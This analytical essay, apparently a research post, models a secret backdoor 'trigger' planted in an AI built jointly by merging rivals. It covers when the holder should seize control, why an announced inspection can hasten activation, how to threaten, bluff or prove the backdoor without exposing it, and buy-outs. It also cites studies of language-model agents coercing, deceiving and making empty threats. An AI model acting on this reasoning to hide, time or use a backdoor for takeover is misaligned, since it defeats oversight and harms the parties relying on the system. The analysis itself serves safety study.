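- **Stealth (S)** is the probability that the trigger still works next period if the holder uses it now.
- **Persistence (P)**, as before, is that probability if the holder leaves the trigger unused.
- **The threshold (T)** is the lowest level of stakes at which the holder will use the trigger.
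- **The discount (w)** is the value today of one unit of payoff next period.

Let G(T) be the average gain when the stakes reach the threshold, and let V be the value of having the trigger. In any period, one of two things happens. If the stakes reach T, the holder gains G(T) on average and has a chance S of keeping a trigger worth V next period. Otherwise it gains nothing and has a chance P of keeping it. This gives

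V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

V appears on both sides. Collecting its terms and dividing gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

For a seizure of control, S is 0. If the seizure succeeds, the holder no longer needs the trigger, and if it fails, the partner knows about the trigger.

Suppose w is 0.9 and the stakes in each period are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. If P is 0.9 and the holder waits for stakes of at least 4, half of all periods meet the threshold, and the stakes in those periods average 5. V is then 2.5 / (0.19 + 0.405), or about 4.20. The table gives V for every threshold at four levels of persistence, with the best threshold for each in bold.

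| Threshold (illustrative) | P = 0.5 | P = 0.7 | P = 0.9 | P = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2 | **3.60** | 3.72 | 3.85 | 3.92 |
| 3 | 3.53 | **3.80** | 4.11 | 4.29 |
| 4 | 3.23 | 3.65 | **4.20** | 4.55 |
| 5 | 2.62 | 3.16 | 3.99 | **4.58** |
| 6 | 1.60 | 2.11 | 3.08 | 4.00 |

A holder who expects to lose the trigger soon should take almost any opportunity, while one with a permanent trigger should wait for a 5 or a 6. If the trigger has a 90% chance of surviving each period (P = 0.9), a holder who insists on a 6 will lose it unused one time in three. A permanent trigger is worth only about a quarter more than one with an even chance of failing each period, because the holder of a fragile trigger can use it early.

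Waiting is more valuable when a few rare moments matter far more than the rest. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, a holder with P = 0.9 should wait for one of the top two instead of the top three. At P = 0.5, it should wait for one of the top three instead of the top five. Axelrod and Iliev warn potential victims not to judge their vulnerability by what happens when little is at stake. Likewise, years of good behavior by the joint AI should not reassure a partner in a merger much if nothing during those years was worth a takeover.

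The best timing is different when the trigger is used for small secret favours. With P at 0.8, Axelrod and Iliev find that raising S from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1 and nearly triples the value of the resource. A holder who could tilt the joint AI's decisions unnoticed would therefore do so often and for small gains, but it would risk losing the trigger, which it might later need to take control.

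The historical cases fit the model to varying degrees. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, relied on four unpatched flaws at once, so it could have stopped working at any time. It also went undetected for 17 months. Under the model, such a weapon is best used early, and Stuxnet's makers apparently did so.

China's use of its control over rare-earth metals looks more like a mistake. In 2010 it controlled 97% of world exports and cut off supplies while Japan was holding a Chinese fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but then Japan, the United States and others invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used a resource that would have lasted, but could be used only once, on a minor dispute. China's export restrictions in 2025 suggest it had kept more of this power than they thought.

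### Using a trigger before it is lost

Israel faced a similar choice in 2024. Its intelligence services had secretly sold Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, pagers and walkie-talkies with explosives hidden inside. According to Axios' *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation* (2024), Israel planned to set off the pagers as the opening blow of an all-out war. It set them off on 17 September, before such a war had begun, because its leaders feared that Hezbollah might be about to discover the explosives. The explosions killed at least nine people, including a child, and wounded about 2,800, according to early reports.

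The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised* reports that Israel learned on 11 September that Hezbollah had sent some of the devices to Iran for examination. Five days later, the prime minister met his security chiefs to decide whether to "use it or lose it". Earlier that year, Israel had used a drone to kill a Hezbollah technician who suspected that the walkie-talkies contained explosives. A holder who fears that a trigger will be found can therefore use it early or try to obstruct whoever is looking for it.

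Accounts of the motive differ. The Jerusalem Post's *Hezbollah beeper blasts* cites sources who denied that a sudden discovery by Hezbollah determined the timing. Their denial could still be true if Israel acted because it feared a discovery that had not yet happened.

*Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work* (Superville, 2024) reports that the walkie-talkie part of the operation began earlier, about ten years before the attack, and that Israel first detonated the walkie-talkies the day after the pagers. Once the pagers had exploded, Hezbollah would presumably have checked all its other equipment. Someone with several triggers might have to use them all at nearly the same time, since the first activation would expose the rest.

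Because of the same pressure, a partner that inspects a joint AI to prevent a takeover could cause one. Suppose the partner announces a thorough new search, and the holder's estimate of P falls from 0.9 to 0.5. In the die example, the best threshold drops from 4 to 2, and the chance that the holder activates the trigger in the current period rises from one half to five sixths. The partner would be safer if it inspected the AI before handing over its assets, or if, before announcing the search, it limited what the AI could do.

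Axelrod and Iliev make a similar argument about the market for software flaws. The more people search for flaws, the less time an attacker can expect to keep one, and the sooner the attacker should use it. Their 2014 paper cited data showing that only 3–5% of the flaws found in two major browsers were independently rediscovered over three years. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains that AI models can now search code and find flaws before attackers do, so the flaws can be fixed first. A trigger in a trained network is not an ordinary coding error, so neither paper gives a value of P for a joint AI. But a holder who expects inspection tools to improve has a reason to use the trigger before they do.

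A holder may also act early because it is losing influence. Mohseni draws on an idea from the theory of conflict. A side that is gaining power can't credibly promise to keep today's terms later, so the side that is losing power may prefer to act while it still can. A company whose staff are gradually leaving the joint organisation would be on the losing side, even if nobody suspected it of anything.

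### What the timing model leaves out

The die example treats the stakes in each period as independent, so a high roll today has no bearing on tomorrow's. A joint AI is more likely to gain power steadily as both sides hand over more decisions. Suppose a successful seizure becomes worth g times as much each period. Waiting one more period is then worthwhile if

w × P × g > 1

If w and P are both 0.9, the prize has to grow by more than 23% per period to justify waiting. If P falls to 0.5, the prize has to more than double. A holder with a durable trigger in a fast-growing AI would therefore wait, and would be more likely to use the trigger as growth slowed. The holder also collects its honest share in the meantime, which makes waiting more attractive than in Axelrod and Iliev's model, where an unused resource yields nothing.

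In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin criticise the model for this independence and for leaving out the losses that can follow an attack, such as the damage to US-German relations over the alleged bugging of the German chancellor's phone. In their alternative, gains and losses depend on time. If both stay constant or shrink at a steady rate, the attacker should act immediately or never, much as in Saklakov's model.

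Paulson and Griffin also simulated gains that rise or fall at random, with 10,000 runs over ten periods. With small steps, the best moment for use was usually the last period, but with steps ten times as large it came much earlier. In their Stuxnet example, larger steps instead often made waiting better, and immediate use was best in only about 35% of runs, down from all of them. These simulations don't give a real holder a rule for when to act, because they pick the best moment after seeing the whole path of gains.

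A more serious omission for a merger is that the model's target never reacts. Axelrod and Iliev leave the interaction between two sides to future work, including the case where each can attack the other. In that case each side also fears what the other fears, a problem Schelling (1958) analysed in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. Even a partner without a trigger can change the stakes. Axelrod (1979) observes in a note to *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the source of the 2014 model, that negotiators can sometimes stage a treaty so that the stakes stay roughly level, as with a gradual troop withdrawal. Neither side then reaches a moment when breaking the agreement is especially rewarding.

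Two rivals could apply this to a merger by handing over assets in small, matched steps. But it would work less well once the joint AI controls most of both sides' resources, because a side with a secret trigger could then gain a lot by using it in any period.

### How people used a secret exploit in a wargame

In the models, the holder estimates its chances accurately and acts on the result. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer studied how people behave with a secret advantage in a crisis. Between 2018 and 2020, they ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. The players ranged from students to nuclear experts and military officers, and more than half described themselves as senior professionals.

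Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the milder scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a disputed region and claimed to rule it. In the severe scenario, it had invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and was considering using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, and the players then explained their choices in surveys.

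Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Some teams had a secret cyber exploit that would stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Others learned from their intelligence services that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. A third group had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and a control group had neither. Teams with the exploit knew it would very probably work, but not how long their access or its effects would last.

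| Position | Used exploit, milder crisis | Used exploit, severe crisis | Nuclear alert, milder crisis | Used nuclear weapons, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45% | 82% | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | About half as often | 92% | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | Not given one | Not given one | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | Not given one | Not given one | 28% | 0% |

The jump in exploit use between the two scenarios fits a threshold rule, and many players who held back in the milder crisis said they were saving the exploit for later. In both scenarios, the most common reason for using it was to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Players also liked it because they thought it was covert and less likely to escalate the conflict than other options. The exploit also encouraged further attacks. In the severe crisis, 43 teams described plans to disable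 the neighbour's nuclear forces, and all but four of them intended to include a cyber attack on its command systems.

Players seem to have been overconfident in the exploit. The briefings described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical words, yet players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. In the severe crisis, just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans. Such overconfidence would hurt a trigger holder in a merger. In the illustrative payoffs, a holder who believes a is 0.6 expects 58 from activation and goes ahead. If a is really 0.4, activation is worth 42 on average, 8 less than the honest share.

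Teams that knew only of their own vulnerability did not rush to strike first. Among their players, 60% in the milder crisis and 48% in the severe one said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, often because they doubted their own weapons would work. But some vulnerable teams authorised lower-ranking commanders to launch, or planned to automate the launch, so that an attack on their command systems could not disarm them. One team with both the exploit and the vulnerability ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour attacked only the command system. A partner that suspected a trigger might likewise set up automatic defences outside the joint AI, and these could also go off by accident.

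The comparison with a merger has limits. Each scenario gave players a single move against an opponent that never responded, so they could not learn from a failed attack or suffer for it. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be. In the severe crisis, each position had only about 25 teams, so the 21% that used nuclear weapons were five teams. The exploit also disabled a weapon that threatened the players' own country, whereas a trigger would take control of a system that was benefiting both sides. People who readily use a secret advantage to prevent a nuclear attack might be much more reluctant to use one against a partner that had kept its word.

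## Threatening to use the trigger

The holder of a trigger could profit without seizing the joint AI by telling its partner that the trigger exists and demanding a larger share in return for not using it. In the illustrative payoffs, a successful seizure destroys 10 of the 100 points and a failed one destroys 40, so the two sides together would do better if they settled than if the holder used the trigger.

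But it is hard to make the threat convincing. The partner will give something up only if it believes the trigger works, and it has little reason to believe this unless the holder tells it or shows it something specific. Anything specific helps the partner disable the trigger, or at least gives it a reason to stop relying on the joint AI. If this is right, the holder can make the threat convincing only by weakening the trigger. The holder could stay vague instead, but a rival with no trigger could make the same vague threat just as easily.

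### Winning and warning

States with secret weapons have the same problem. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) distinguishes using force to win a fight from using it to warn a rival, and places nuclear weapons and cyber operations at opposite ends of the range between the two.

Knowing about a nuclear missile does little to help anyone stop it, so a state can show off its missiles without weakening them. The Soviet Union kept most military matters secret, but it paraded missiles through Red Square and let satellites observe its bases. A cyber weapon, however, usually depends on a flaw that the target would fix if it knew about it. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

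Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. An attacker might be willing to reveal its advantage and settle, but the target can't credibly promise to leave the flaw open. They cite Pearl Harbor as an older example. Japan could not warn the United States that it was able to attack, because the Americans would have dispersed their fleet.

Staying silent is dangerous too. In a nuclear crisis, a state that has secretly disabled its rival's command system sees no need to back down, and neither does the rival, which still trusts its own weapons. Something similar could happen in a merger. Suppose a holder whose trigger has a 90% chance of success asks for 85 of the 100 points without saying why. The partner refuses because it thinks the worst that can follow is a return to separate development, where it would get 30. The holder then activates the trigger, which is worth 82 to it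 on average and leaves the partner with 5. Both would have been better off with the 85–15 split.

Apart from bluffs, Gartzke and Lindsay find that a secret cyber advantage might win concessions only if the target has discovered it and can't repair the damage in time. Even then, the target might attack before it loses more of its weapons. If the target can repair the damage, the advantage is gone, but the target has learned that its rival is hostile, which makes the crisis worse.

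They allow some exceptions. Criminals who lock a victim's computer and demand a ransom often get paid, because they ask for less than it would cost to investigate or reinstall the system. An attacker may also have put devices in hardware that the victim can't reach quickly. In both cases the victim knows about the attack but can't easily undo it, so a trigger's value as a threat depends on how well it would still work after being disclosed.

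### When revealing a secret pays

States sometimes reveal secret capabilities on purpose. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that this can make sense in a long peacetime competition, depending mainly on whether the state has other ways to do the same job and how well the rival could respond. A state should hide its only means of doing something if the rival could easily counter it, but it can risk revealing one of several means if the rival would take years to adapt.

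Their examples come from the Cold War. An earlier essay by Green and Long, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), describes CANOPY WING, an American programme to disrupt Soviet military command, which is known mainly from East German intelligence sources. The programme offered a great advantage in a war, but the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the Americans kept it secret. By contrast, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about it. The Americans had other ways to listen, and they could expect the Soviet air defence forces to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

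The United States changed its mind about hiding its ability to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s it kept this ability secret because it had few other sources of warning and thought the Soviets could soon make their submarines harder to find. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the Soviets responded by building longer-range missiles and keeping their submarines close to home. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of this ability, and admirals discussed it openly before Congress. Long explained in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (International Security, 2021) that the Americans had become confident the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines whatever they learned about American tracking.

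Long was more doubtful about revealing a secret in a crisis, because the rival might back down, fix the weakness, and return to the dispute two years later. Revealing the secret is therefore worthwhile only if the state can lock in what it gained. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu are more optimistic in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*. They use a formal model to identify three situations in which revealing a secret capability in a crisis can be worthwhile: when it substitutes for military action, when it reduces the risk while both sides are pushing towards war, and when it makes up for weakness on the battlefield.

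Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state need not choose between concealing a weapon and revealing it, because it can show what the weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long had made a similar point in their 2017 essay about stealth aircraft. The United States apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while feeding them false technical details, and in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. Holmes adds that a weapon nobody has practised with may fail when its owner needs it. In a separate exchange, *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the risk that such technology spreads. For a trigger, the equivalent risk is that the partner learns to use it.

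By these tests, most holders should keep the trigger secret. A party to a merger will probably have only one trigger and no way to replace it. A threat against a partner also resembles a crisis more than a long competition, since the partner will start working on a remedy at once. The argument for revealing a trigger depends almost entirely on the partner being unable to respond well.

### What the partner can do once it knows

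Switching the joint AI off is the quickest response and works against any trigger, as long as the switch doesn't depend on the AI. But a holder who can activate the trigger within seconds may act before the partner's managers can meet and agree on a shutdown. A shutdown also stops everything the AI was running for both sides.

The partner could restore a version from before the trigger was added, if one exists. But the holder has no reason to say when the tampering happened. If it happened during the original training, there may be no clean version, and the rivals would have to start again.

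Retraining takes longer, and a partner that can't detect the trigger can't be sure that retraining has removed it. The partner can also isolate the AI without finding the trigger, by cutting off the channels through which the holder might send the input or by taking away the AI's control over money and machines. But an AI that can no longer act is worth much less to both sides.

After any of these responses, the partner still wouldn't know what the AI had already done. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, a company discovers after nine months that its coding AI is compromised. Government and industry then have to rebuild years of infrastructure because nobody can tell the safe code from the rest. A partner that had let a joint AI design its factories or write its software would face a similar doubt, and might give up a good deal to avoid having to rebuild.

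The partner can prepare for such a threat before it suspects anything by keeping dated copies of the AI, insisting on a separate off switch, and maintaining some ability to work alone. It can take these precautions without accusing anyone, and they reduce what the holder can gain from a threat. The holder can prepare too, by timing the threat for when a shutdown would harm the partner most.

### The price of a threat

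Let *r*, the survival after disclosure, be the probability that the trigger still works once the holder has told the partner about it. Suppose that if the two can't agree on a new division, the holder activates the trigger. With probability *r* it works, and the holder gets 90 and the partner 0. Otherwise they scrap the AI and each gets 30 from separate development. Their disagreement points are

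holder: 90r + 30(1 − r) = 30 + 60r

partner: 0 × r + 30(1 − r) = 30 − 30r

These add up to 60 + 30r. Keeping the honest joint AI is worth 100, so an agreement creates a surplus of 40 − 30r. Under the Nash solution, the holder gets its disagreement point plus half the surplus:

30 + 60r + (40 − 30r) / 2 = 50 + 45r

The partner gets the remaining 50 − 45r.

| Survival after disclosure (illustrative) | Holder if talks fail | Partner if talks fail | Holder's share | Partner's share |
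|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 45 | 22.5 | 61.25 | 38.75 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 15 | 72.5 | 27.5 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 7.5 | 83.75 | 16.25 |
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 95 | 5 |

If the trigger is certain to survive disclosure, its holder gets 95 points by threatening to use it, more than the 90 from a successful seizure, because the two sides also share the 10 points that a seizure would have destroyed.

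A larger loss from scrapping the AI would benefit the holder only if the partner would lose more than the holder. If scrapping left each side with 10 instead of 30, the holder's share would still be 50 + 45r, because both disagreement points would fall by the same amount. If scrapping left the holder with 30 and the partner with 10, the holder's share would be 60 + 35r.

The holder has to compare the threat with silent use, which is worth 82 when *a*, the probability that an unannounced activation succeeds, is 0.9. The threat is better if

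50 + 45r > 82

so *r* must exceed about 0.71. A holder with a weaker trigger has less to lose by speaking. If *a* is 0.7, silent use is worth 66 and the threat is better once *r* exceeds about 0.36.

The analysis so far assumes that the holder loses nothing by revealing what it did. In practice it might face lawsuits, lose other business partners, or have to keep working with a partner that never trusts it again. Someone acting alone inside a company could hardly demand money without giving some clue to their identity. Suppose exposure reduces the holder's payoff by 20, whether or not the two sides agree. The division stays the same, but the threat is now worth 30 + 45*r*, which exceeds the honest share of 50 only if *r* is above about 0.44.

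With that cost, threatening can't beat silent use at *a* = 0.9, because it would earn only 75 points even if the trigger were certain to survive. If we also assume that a warned partner is at least as hard to overcome as an unsuspecting one, *r* can't be higher than *a*. Threatening is then the best choice only when both probabilities are between about 0.44 and 0.57, and even there it earns less than 6 points more than honest sharing. The holder does best to use a more reliable trigger silently and to do nothing with a less reliable one.

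### When the two sides disagree about the trigger

The formula assumes that both sides know *r*. Suppose the holder puts it at 0.9 and the partner at 0.4. If talks fail, the holder expects 84 points and the partner expects 18, and neither will accept less. Together they demand 102 points from a total of 100, so no agreement is possible. Such a gap is quite plausible, since players in the wargame that Schneider and colleagues ran were overconfident about their own secret exploit.

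Delay makes agreement harder as well. If the partner works on a remedy during the negotiation, *r* might fall from 0.8 to 0.4, which would reduce the holder's share from 86 to 68. A holder who expects this will set a short deadline, which leaves the partner less time to find out whether the threat is real.

Tests on AI agents suggest that threats can win a bargain but often prevent any agreement. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models negotiate a meeting time for their users. When they told one agent to coerce the other, it got its preferred time in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when it negotiated fairly. But 44.7% of the coercive runs ended with no meeting, often because the other agent offered a compromise and the first one held out for more. These negotiations stopped after eight turns instead of the usual twelve, so some might have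 succeeded with more time. The stakes were also much lower than in a merger, where the agents might take more care to avoid a breakdown or be more willing to fight.

Smith and colleagues also tested agents whose job was to approve or reject requests. When these agents rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion in 80% of cases and usually added that it had no bearing on their decision. They approved some requests after threats, but never gave the threat as the reason. The agents may have been persuaded by arguments that came with the threat, or the arguments may have let them give in without admitting it. A holder who wants a settlement might likewise offer the partner a respectable reason for a new division, such as a claim to have contributed more.

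### Proving that the trigger exists

A holder can close part of the gap in beliefs with a demonstration. For example, the holder might make an isolated copy of the joint AI take an unusual action that the partner has chosen. The kind of trigger determines what the demonstration reveals.

With the black-box undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, the holder could prove that it has a trigger without giving it away. These backdoors rely on digital signatures, which only the owner of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Each activated input carries a signature made for that input. This makes the backdoor non-replicable, meaning that seeing activated inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The partner could therefore pick the inputs and the desired answers, watch the holder succeed every time, and still be unable to use the trigger on other inputs.

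Their white-box undetectable backdoors can't be demonstrated safely, because the holder activates them by adding the same secret quantity to every input. A partner that sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. The model in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* avoids this weakness by also using signatures, but this works only because obfuscation stops the partner from reading the secret key in the network. In a merger with strict inspection, the trigger most likely to pass may therefore be the one the holder can't safely demonstrate.

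Non-replicability keeps the partner from using the trigger, but not from switching the AI off or isolating it. A demonstration may even help the partner build an alarm, because the partner can record what happens inside the copy during activation. A successful demonstration thus raises the partner's belief in the trigger but may lower *r*. It also proves little about reach, since an AI that gives one wrong answer on command might still fail to take over two companies.

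In *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, Neuman and Poznansky (2016) propose that an attacker sacrifice one secret to show that it has others. The attacker privately tells its target about a flaw the target hadn't found, without exploiting it. The target can fix the flaw, but it now has reason to think the attacker has others at least as good. Giving up a valuable secret also shows that the attacker is serious, and because nobody else knows, the target can concede without embarrassment. Neuman and Poznansky acknowledge that the method requires a stock of several secrets and that revealing one may expose the rest.

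That risk is especially serious in a merger. The computer flaws a state can exploit are spread over many separate systems, so fixing one leaves the others open. But a holder's triggers would all be in the same joint AI, so a partner that learns of one can remove them all by scrapping the system or restoring a version that predates them.

### Believing that the holder would act

Even if the holder proves that the trigger works, others may doubt that the holder would use it. This doubt seriously weakens nuclear threats, because carrying them out might be suicidal. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites scholars who think it is extremely difficult to make nuclear threats believable for any purpose beyond self-defence, and considers whether automating the response would help.

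The doubt is smaller for a trigger, because activation benefits the holder if it works. But suppose the partner refuses to pay and leaves the AI running. The holder could back down and keep its honest 50, or activate the trigger and expect 30 + 60*r*. It should carry out the threat only if *r* exceeds one third. If *r* is lower, a partner that knows the numbers can safely refuse. The holder could try to get around this by setting the trigger to fire automatically unless payment arrives by a certain date. But if the partner misjudged the deadline or a message got lost, the trigger would fire even though both sides wanted a deal.

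The ability to make binding commitments is also useful for honest cooperation, but *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that it supports threats as readily as promises. AI agents that merge because they can bind themselves reliably would therefore also be good at making threats that a company would struggle to make credible.

A record of following through on threats may do little to make later threats work. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of states in simulated nuclear crises and made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and consistently failed to follow through, while Anthropic's Claude made 34 and acted more in line with its words. The models explicitly considered whether an opponent had shown itself willing to act.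 Yet opponents de-escalated after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's, although 34 threats are too few to rule out a real difference.

A partner might also wonder why the holder is making a threat, since a holder with an excellent trigger could have seized control without warning. In the example where exposure carries a penalty of 20, only holders whose trigger has less than a 57% chance of working gain by threatening, so a partner that uses the same numbers should conclude that the trigger is mediocre. The holder could answer that it wants a larger share without ruining anyone, or that it prefers a certain gain to a gamble. Either answer might be true, but a holder with a poor trigger would also give them.

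### Paying once and paying again

The holder still has the trigger after it is paid, so it can demand more. If *r* is 0.5, the partner gets 27.5 by paying and expects 15 if it refuses, so it gains 12.5 by paying. It should refuse the first demand if it expects to lose more than 12.5 to later ones. In general, the partner gains 20 − 15*r* by paying, which is only 8 when *r* is 0.8. With a better trigger, smaller later demands are enough to cancel the gain from paying, so the partner needs more trust in the holder's promise to stop.

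*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a similar problem on a larger scale, which is how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not overrun them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. The United States could send signals that a state planning to attack would be unwilling to send, or take steps that would make an attack difficult or impossible. The holder of a trigger might send such a signal by leaving a large deposit with a third party, to be forfeited if the holder makes another demand. Making further demands difficult or impossible would mean giving up the trigger, which is a different bargain from threatening to use it.

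The partner also has trouble making credible promises. Gartzke and Lindsay warn that a state can repudiate a deal once the advantage that produced it has faded, and a partner that makes concessions today will presumably keep looking for the trigger. The holder will therefore want something it can keep, such as machines or ownership rights, rather than a larger weight in the joint AI's goal, which the partner might later reverse. Making the concessions in stages would protect the partner, since it could stop if the holder asked for more. But it could also stop as soon as it had removed the trigger, so the holder would accept this arrangement only if it expected the trigger to last.

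### Threats with no trigger behind them

A party without a trigger can make the same demands. Suppose the partner hears a threat and puts the chance that it is real at *q*. If it refuses and the threat is empty, nothing happens and it keeps its 50. If the threat is real, it expects 30 − 30r. On average, refusing therefore costs it

q × (20 + 30r)

and it should be willing to pay up to that amount to make the threat go away. If *r* would be 0.8 for a real trigger, the partner should pay up to 22 points when it thinks the threat is as likely real as not, and almost 9 points when it thinks there is only a one-in-five chance. A bluffer who asks for little may therefore get it from a partner that mostly doesn't believe the story.

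The consequences of exposure limit bluffing, since a partner is unlikely to treat a party that falsely claims to have sabotaged the joint AI as an honest ally. If making the claim lowers the bluffer's payoff by 20, the bluffer needs a payment of more than 20 to come out ahead, and the partner will pay that much only if *q* is above about 0.45. The partner also risks its reputation by paying, since others who learn of the payment may try the same thing.

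Refusing to demonstrate the trigger is weak evidence of a bluff, because a real holder would also refuse if anyone who saw the trigger could copy it. A successful demonstration can also mislead, because neural networks often have natural weaknesses that lead to wrong answers, and a bluffer who has found one could present it as a trigger. The partner can make this harder by choosing the test inputs and required answers itself, at random and shortly before the test.

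A party can also bluff by exploiting a false alarm from its partner's own inspections. Gartzke and Lindsay consider a target whose security system raises a false alarm that the target can't clear. The target then believes it is at a disadvantage, and its rival can demand concessions for an attack that never took place. In a merger, an inspection tool might wrongly flag a joint AI that has no trigger, and the other party could hint that the tool was right. This is dangerous because a frightened partner may shut the AI down before anyone can explain.

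A party that only wants a somewhat larger share may do better with a more ordinary lie. In the scheduling tests by Smith and colleagues, agents told to deceive got their preferred time in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% of runs ended without a meeting. Coercive agents did much worse. A company could exaggerate how well it would do alone. In the illustrative numbers, convincing its partner that its fallback is 40 instead of 30 would gain the company 5 points, and the company would have much less to lose if the partner found out.

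## Giving up the trigger in return for a larger share

A holder that threatens to use its trigger gives the partner a chance to disable it. The two sides could avoid this if the partner first binds itself to give a larger share to a holder who proves that it has a trigger, and promises not to exploit what it learns. The holder then proves that it has one, collects the larger share and gives the trigger up. This buy-out keeps the joint AI running, so both sides could do better than if the holder used the trigger.

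Rational parties would never need to use a secret advantage if buy-outs always worked, but buy-outs can fail for the same reasons that rational states go to war. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so they would do better to divide whatever is in dispute roughly in proportion to their strength. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* draws on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 account of why rational states fight anyway. States may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a settlement. A secret trigger creates both problems, because only its holder knows about it and using it breaks an agreement.

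### A proposal to pay for proof

Users of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, discussed buy-outs in June 2017 under the post *Self-modification as a game theory problem*. The post compared cooperating with a rival AI to building a successor, because in both cases an AI must rely on a mind it can't fully understand. It followed *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a more mathematical post about when a program can safely accept another program as its successor.

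One commenter thought that advanced AIs would always go to war, because any source code they showed each other could be fake. The main opponent of this view replied that war wastes resources and that sufficiently rational agents would find a way to avoid it. If they disagreed about who would win, they could simulate the war, or fight it in 1% of the universe, and commit to accepting the result. They could also merge much as Dai had proposed, with both watching the joint AI being built and gradually transferring their resources to it.

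This defender proposed a buy-out to deal with hidden advantages. Suppose A demands a larger share because it has a secret that would help it win a war. B asks for proof, but A replies that revealing the secret would waste it. They could then agree on a way to check the secret, and B could commit beforehand to give A a larger share if the check succeeds. B might do this by letting A watch it build a successor AI that visibly contains the commitment.

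Other commenters raised several objections:

- A lack of information bad enough to make agents fight might also make them refuse to exchange information. The commenter who suspected this wanted someone to test it with a formal model.
- B can't show A the code of its successor without exposing its own secrets. Both sides might therefore have to reveal everything to a neutral arbiter that controls all the relevant resources, which would mean building the merged AI before they could start bargaining.
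- A weakens its advantage just by mentioning it, because B can start looking for it.

The most damaging objection was the question "what if the advantage is a way to partially cheat in precommitments?" If A can break promises without B noticing, B can't rely on A's side of any deal, including a deal to reveal and give up that ability. A trigger is this kind of advantage, because the rivals build the joint AI so that neither can go back on the compromise, and the trigger lets one of them do so.

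### Conditional disclosure

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) formally models such deals. Each player has some private information, called its type, and everyone knows how likely each combination of types is. Each player submits a device, a binding instruction that can respond to the other players' devices. The device determines its owner's action and which of the other players learn its owner's type. Players can withhold their type, but they can't prove that they have a different one.

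DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, the usual name for a result showing that players who can punish each other can sustain a wide range of outcomes. An outcome can be an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its device alone, if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must be feasible, so some joint plan must produce it. Second, the other players must have a punishment τ for each player j such that, whatever j's type t_j is,

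x_j(t_j) ≥ max_b E[u_j(t, b, τ) | t_j]

Here x_j(t_j) is what j expects from the agreement, and u_j is j's payoff when the players' types are t, j takes action b and the others carry out the punishment. E is the average over what j doesn't know about the others. Under this condition, no player could do better by refusing the agreement and choosing the best response to the punishment.

Simple devices can sustain such an outcome. If all the other players submit the agreed device, each device discloses its owner's type and carries out its owner's part of the plan. If one player submits anything else, the other devices hide their owners' types from that player and punish it. An earlier theorem by Forges assumed no verifiable disclosure, so it covered only agreements under which no player gains by imitating another type. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this restriction because players must prove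 their types before they benefit.

The main example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and if country 2 refuses, they go to war. Country 2's army may be weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 would lose if it attacked the wrong one. Inspectors who came to measure the army would also find the weak point.

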